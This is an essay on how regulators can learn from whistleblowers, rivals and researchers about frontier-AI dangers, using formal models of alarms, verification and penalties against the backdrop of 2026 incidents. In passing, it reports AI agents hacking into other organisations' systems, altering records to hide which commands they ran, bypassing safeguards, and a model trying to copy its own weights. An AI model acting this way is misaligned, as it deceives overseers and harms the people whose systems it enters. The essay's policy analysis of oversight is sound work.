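Lupia and McCubbins used their 1994 model to work out when a legislature in a similar position can learn anything from an informed sentinel. Once an agency has proposed a new policy, events follow in this order:

1. The sentinel tells the legislature that the proposal is "better" or "worse", truthfully or not.
2. A verifier reveals the truth with probability v. Otherwise the legislature hears nothing more.
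3. The legislature decides whether to pay to find out the truth for itself.
4. It accepts or rejects the proposal.

In an AI case, the sentinel might be an employee who says a model is more dangerous than its developer admits. The verifier might be an outside evaluator who has seen the same tests. The regulator could then pay for an inspection before deciding whether to act against the developer.

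Four conditions help the legislature learn from the sentinel: a penalty for lying, costly action by someone who knows the truth, interests the two share, and a chance of verification. Outside a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are missing, the legislature learns nothing from the alarm.

A penalty for lying deters only lies that would gain the sentinel less than the expected penalty. Suppose that, on a line from 0 to 1, the legislature's ideal policy is at 0.3, the existing policy is at 0.6, and the expected penalty is 0.1. If the sentinel says "better", the legislature knows that the proposal isn't at 0.65, because a lie about it could gain the sentinel at most 0.05. The proposal could still be at 0.9, where a lie might gain the sentinel 0.3. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a developer has most to gain from lying about a danger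 that would stop a major release.

An action that requires a sacrifice shows how much someone cares. In the model, proposing a policy uses an agency's resources, so the legislature can infer that an agency that proposes one wants a noticeable change. A sentinel can send a similar signal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were behaving irresponsibly, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

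A legislature can believe a sentinel who is known to want the same outcome it does, but it should ignore one who is known to want the opposite and faces no expected penalty. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that regulators will often find sentinels who share their interests. The groups that complain are usually those that gain or lose most from regulation, while legislators and agencies have to answer to both sides and so take positions between them. Bawn adds that legislators usually know what such groups want but are less sure what the current policy is doing. Similarly, an AI regulator can probably guess what a developer or a campaign group will ask for, but not how dangerous the latest model is.

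Verification may reveal the truth, and a sentinel who expects that is less likely to lie.

### The price of a false complaint

A developer might be tempted to tell a regulator, falsely, that a rival has hidden a dangerous test result. If the verifier exposes the lie, the developer will lose $10 million in fines and damaged reputation, so t = 10. The probability of exposure is v, which makes the expected penalty t × v. With v = 0.2, the expected penalty is $2 million, and lying is profitable if delaying the rival is worth more than that. Raising v to 0.6 raises this threshold to $6 million.

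The regulator could get the same deterrent effect by leaving v at 0.2 and tripling the penalty to $30 million. But if delaying the rival were worth $8 million, neither reform would deter the lie. The regulator would discover it 60% of the time with more verification, but only 20% of the time with the larger penalty. In the model, too, verification helps the legislature more reliably than penalties do, because only verification can reveal the truth directly.

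Lupia and McCubbins point out that officials must also punish the liars they catch. If officials punished only half of those they caught, a gain of just $1 million would make lying worthwhile for the developer at v = 0.2, as would $3 million at v = 0.6.

For many AI hazards, v will be low unless someone can inspect the developer. A regulator can check a rival's complaint that a public model gives out bomb-making instructions by trying the prompt, but if the rival alleges that managers buried a test result, the evidence is on the developer's computers. A regulator with the power to inspect those computers can take complaints more seriously, even from people it distrusts, because they know that it may check. This makes alarms more believable, including many that the regulator never follows up, and it also lets the regulator put more trust in what the developer reports about itself.

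Letting inspectors in doesn't guarantee a high v. After the attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the researchers couldn't query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it.

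The records were also imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents at some point made it look as if they had run different commands from the ones they ran. METR described this as small-scale. Still, an inspector who relies on records that AI agents can alter might confirm something false, whereas the verifier in the 1994 model is never wrong.

The model also assumes that the sentinel knows the truth, so any false report is a lie. But an employee who has read one alarming test result may be honestly mistaken. Suppose she is 70% sure of her claim and the law imposes the same penalty of 10 on every false report. Her expected penalty is 0.6 when v is 0.2 (0.3 × 0.2 × 10), and 1.8 when v is 0.6. Better inspection would then discourage honest people as well as liars. Lawmakers can prevent this by punishing only people who know their report is false.

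### Complaints that come from one side

A sentinel who never lies can still mislead a regulator by complaining about only one kind of mistake, as the students did about their grades. The economist Canice Prendergast modeled this bias among people who deal with public officials. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives the example of a guilty suspect whom the police fail to arrest, and who has no reason to point out the mistake.

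This gives officials a reason to approve too many claims. Suppose an official thinks a claim for a benefit has a 30% chance of being valid. She ought to refuse it. But if she does, the claimant will complain, and there is a 30% chance that an investigation will find her at fault. If she approves the claim, nobody will complain or investigate.

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) argues that when officials are strongly tempted to give in, a bureaucracy can do better by ignoring some legitimate complaints, taking longer over decisions and tilting its oversight against the people who complain, even though these practices look like faults. If the official's superiors ignored half of all complaints, her risk from refusing the claim would fall to 15%.

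Complaints are more useful when the people who make them want what the overseer wants. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that in such cases feedback improves decisions and giving complainants more information always helps.

Even a biased sentinel can be informative if the listener can check the evidence. Cameron and Gordon use the example of civil engineers, whose trade association will always give America's roads and bridges a failing grade because its members want the work. Voters learn nothing from the grade, but they might learn something from a photograph of a cracked bridge if they can easily confirm that it is genuine. If the engineers stopped complaining, voters could reasonably take their silence as good news.

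Cameron and Gordon expect more from an election challenger, who will gladly expose any mistake by the incumbent, whether she spent too much or too little. But the challenger won't mention her successes, and if voters can't check his claims, the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

### Too many true alarms

Honest alarms can also lose their value by becoming too common. In *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec model a lower court that may not rule as a higher court wants. A potential whistleblower, such as a dissenting judge, knows the facts of the case and can raise an alarm at some burden to themselves. The higher court sees the ruling and the alarm but not the facts, and must decide whether the case is worth the time to review.

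The whistleblower in this model never raises a false alarm, because the higher court would discover the facts on review and uphold the ruling. But she may raise alarms about departures that the higher court considers too minor to be worth reviewing. The court then expects less from each alarm and reviews fewer of the cases she flags. Cameron and Gordon compare her to the boy who cried wolf, although her alarms are true.

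A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can weaken deterrence. Each violation by a developer does between 0 and 100 units of harm, with every value equally likely. An investigation prevents the harm but takes up resources worth between 0 and 100 units to the regulator, depending on how busy it is. The regulator doesn't know how serious a particular violation is, so it investigates an alarm if the average harm behind such alarms is greater than the value of those resources.

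| What the employee reports | Average harm behind an alarm | Chance that the regulator investigates an alarm | Risk to a developer considering a violation with a harm of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every violation | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Violations above 60 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Violations above 95 | 97.5 | 97.5% | 0% |

The employee deters the violation best by ignoring small problems without ignoring nearly everything. Beim and colleagues similarly find that lower courts comply most when whistleblowers raise a moderate number of alarms.

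They also find that a whistleblower who shares all of the higher court's preferences raises too many alarms. Suppose this whistleblower is an employee who normally reports violations with a harm above 60, and she sees one with a harm of 55. The regulator's average cost in the cases it takes up is 40, so investigating this one looks worthwhile to both her and the regulator. She doesn't consider that the regulator will take her alarms less seriously if it comes to expect cases like this, which weakens the threat against worse violations.

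The result applies less strongly to an AI regulator that receives evidence with the alarm. In the model, the higher court can't distinguish a serious alarm from a minor one without a full review. An official who receives a log showing that a model tried to copy its own weights can see at once that the report deserves more attention than a complaint about a rude answer. A regulator can therefore accept many reports if it requires evidence with each one and has someone to sort them.

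### Employees, rivals, researchers and campaigners

Employees who own shares in a developer usually profit when it releases a model, so they are biased toward silence. One who reports a danger anyway is more believable because she is acting against her financial interest. This reasoning doesn't apply to an employee who is disgruntled or already intends to join a competitor.

Beim and colleagues' result is a reason not to make reporting effortless for employees, since some difficulty in speaking up discourages trivial alarms. But AI regulators are probably far from having too many reports from insiders, and the risks to employees who speak up still look high. In *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dugan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Asked about this in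 October 2026, Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns.

A rival developer resembles an election challenger, except that its own practices may be just as bad. If both companies run agents with weak monitoring, neither wants a regulator to ask about it. A rival is more likely to complain about something that only its competitor does, and may exaggerate to delay a release. A regulator should give little weight to such a complaint if it can't check it, but when it can, the rival is a well-informed watchdog that it doesn't have to pay.

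Independent researchers come closest to what Cameron and Gordon call a neutral conduit, someone with no stake in the outcome who reports everything they know. But a researcher is more likely to gain recognition for breaking a model's safeguards than for failing to, so published findings probably make models look worse than the full set of tests would. Researchers' findings are easy to verify because other people can repeat a test on a public model. Still, one more jailbreak among hundreds may seem unimportant, even if it unlocks help with a weapon.

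Campaigners are more like the civil engineers. A group that wants governments to stop AI development will issue warnings whatever the latest test results are, and a trade association that opposes regulation will call every proposed rule harmful. These claims shouldn't change a regulator's mind much, but a document that either group passes on might. Campaigners could also get more attention by issuing warnings selectively. Beim and colleagues cite evidence that the US Supreme Court is more likely to hear a case when the solicitor general, who represents the federal government there, asks it to. They explain that her support shows a case is important because she intervenes selectively.

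Former employees can be hard to classify. At a New York City Council hearing in October, Coxon testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. He knows more about AI companies than most campaigners do, but an inspector can't verify his forecast by examining a company's servers. If Coxon had described a particular test that his managers ignored, an inspector could have looked for it.

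### Who can investigate

A regulator that believes an alarm may lack the power to act on it. The table covers the four public bodies most likely to receive an alarm about a frontier model in California, the European Union or the United Kingdom.

| Body | How it can get more information | What it can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No power under SB 53 to require a technical investigation | Pass the report to other agencies |
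| California's Attorney General | Subpoenas | Sue for civil penalties |
| EU AI Office | Demands for documents, and its own evaluations | Ask the Commission to restrict or withdraw a model, and to impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests that developers agree to | Warn the developer and the government |

In California, incident reports go to an office that usually responds to disasters such as fires and earthquakes, while the Attorney General has the power to compel evidence. This division does little harm if the office quickly recognizes a serious report and passes it on. But SB 53 lets a developer file a short, plain statement, which someone without expertise in AI could easily misjudge.

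The UK institute, by contrast, employs people who know how to test frontier models, but it is not a regulator and can't order a company to open its records or stop a test. The EU AI Office has the broadest legal powers of the four, but in November 2026 even the Commission lacked an overall picture of the year's incidents.

Using these powers takes skilled people. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI took 18 person-days (three people for six days) and covered only one week of the agents' activity. An office with five qualified investigators, each working 220 days a year, could do about 61 such reviews a year (5 × 220/18). If a full investigation took ten times as long, the office could do about six. Stein and colleagues' estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditing staff seems less excessive given these numbers, although their auditors would do much more than respond to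 alarms.

A shortage of investigators also makes alarms less believable. If the office with capacity for six full investigations received 12 alarms a year and chose among them at random, it could verify half, so v would be 0.5. With a penalty of 10, the expected penalty for a false complaint would be 5. If the number of alarms rose to 60, v would fall to 0.1 and the expected penalty to 1, so more people would find it worthwhile to lie. Choosing the most serious alarms would be better than choosing at random, but a liar can make a false alarm sound serious.

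### What officials did after the alarms of 2026

The US Senate's response began with a letter to OpenAI from Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee responsible for disaster management. He sent it on September 9, 50 days after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he asked 16 detailed questions and requested answers and documents by October 1. He called OpenAI's decision to continue testing after detecting rogue behavior "reckless".

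Senate committees can issue subpoenas, but Hawley's letter was not one. OpenAI replied publicly that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report. It is unclear whether the company also gave him the documents. His subcommittee held a hearing on September 30 without OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes Hawley as saying that Altman had declined an invitation. Witnesses described the attack, and Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

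Another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess OpenAI's models. This was also a request, and OpenAI responded with the same statement.

On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for information, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has acted against firms that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. With the documents it demanded, it can compare what a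 company told the public about safety with what its staff wrote at the time.

The Hugging Face alarm did not start this investigation. Axios reported in September that the FTC had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, though CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start only to "this summer". The incidents may still have shaped what the agency asked for. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* adds that people at several other AI companies received similar demands. By then the investigation had produced no public findings.

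California's Department of Justice has also subpoenaed OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta, who runs the department, as saying developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. The subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation.

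Meta agreed to attend the New York City Council's hearing on October 5, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted only after the council threatened subpoenas, according to its speaker, Julie Menin, in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026). SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city subpoenaed it. The representatives who came testified under oath, but Menin complained that none of the four could quantify the risk of a catastrophe, which would be hard for anyone to do. Dwyer's reply about the dismissed researchers is more instructive, because it shows that a council can make a company send a witness and still get one who wasn't involved in the decision.

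The Australian inquiry into the Medicare intrusion had OpenAI's admission that it had responded poorly, and officials could also confirm the breach from the government's own systems without the company's help. They would find it much harder to compel engineers in San Francisco to give evidence about why the agent had kept trying to get in, or why OpenAI was slow to tell the government.

Courts may be able to issue orders sooner than these inquiries can. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. If a judge granted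 it, alarms about OpenAI's agents would have led to compulsory inspection. Meanwhile, OpenAI voluntarily paused some training after an agent bypassed several safeguards.
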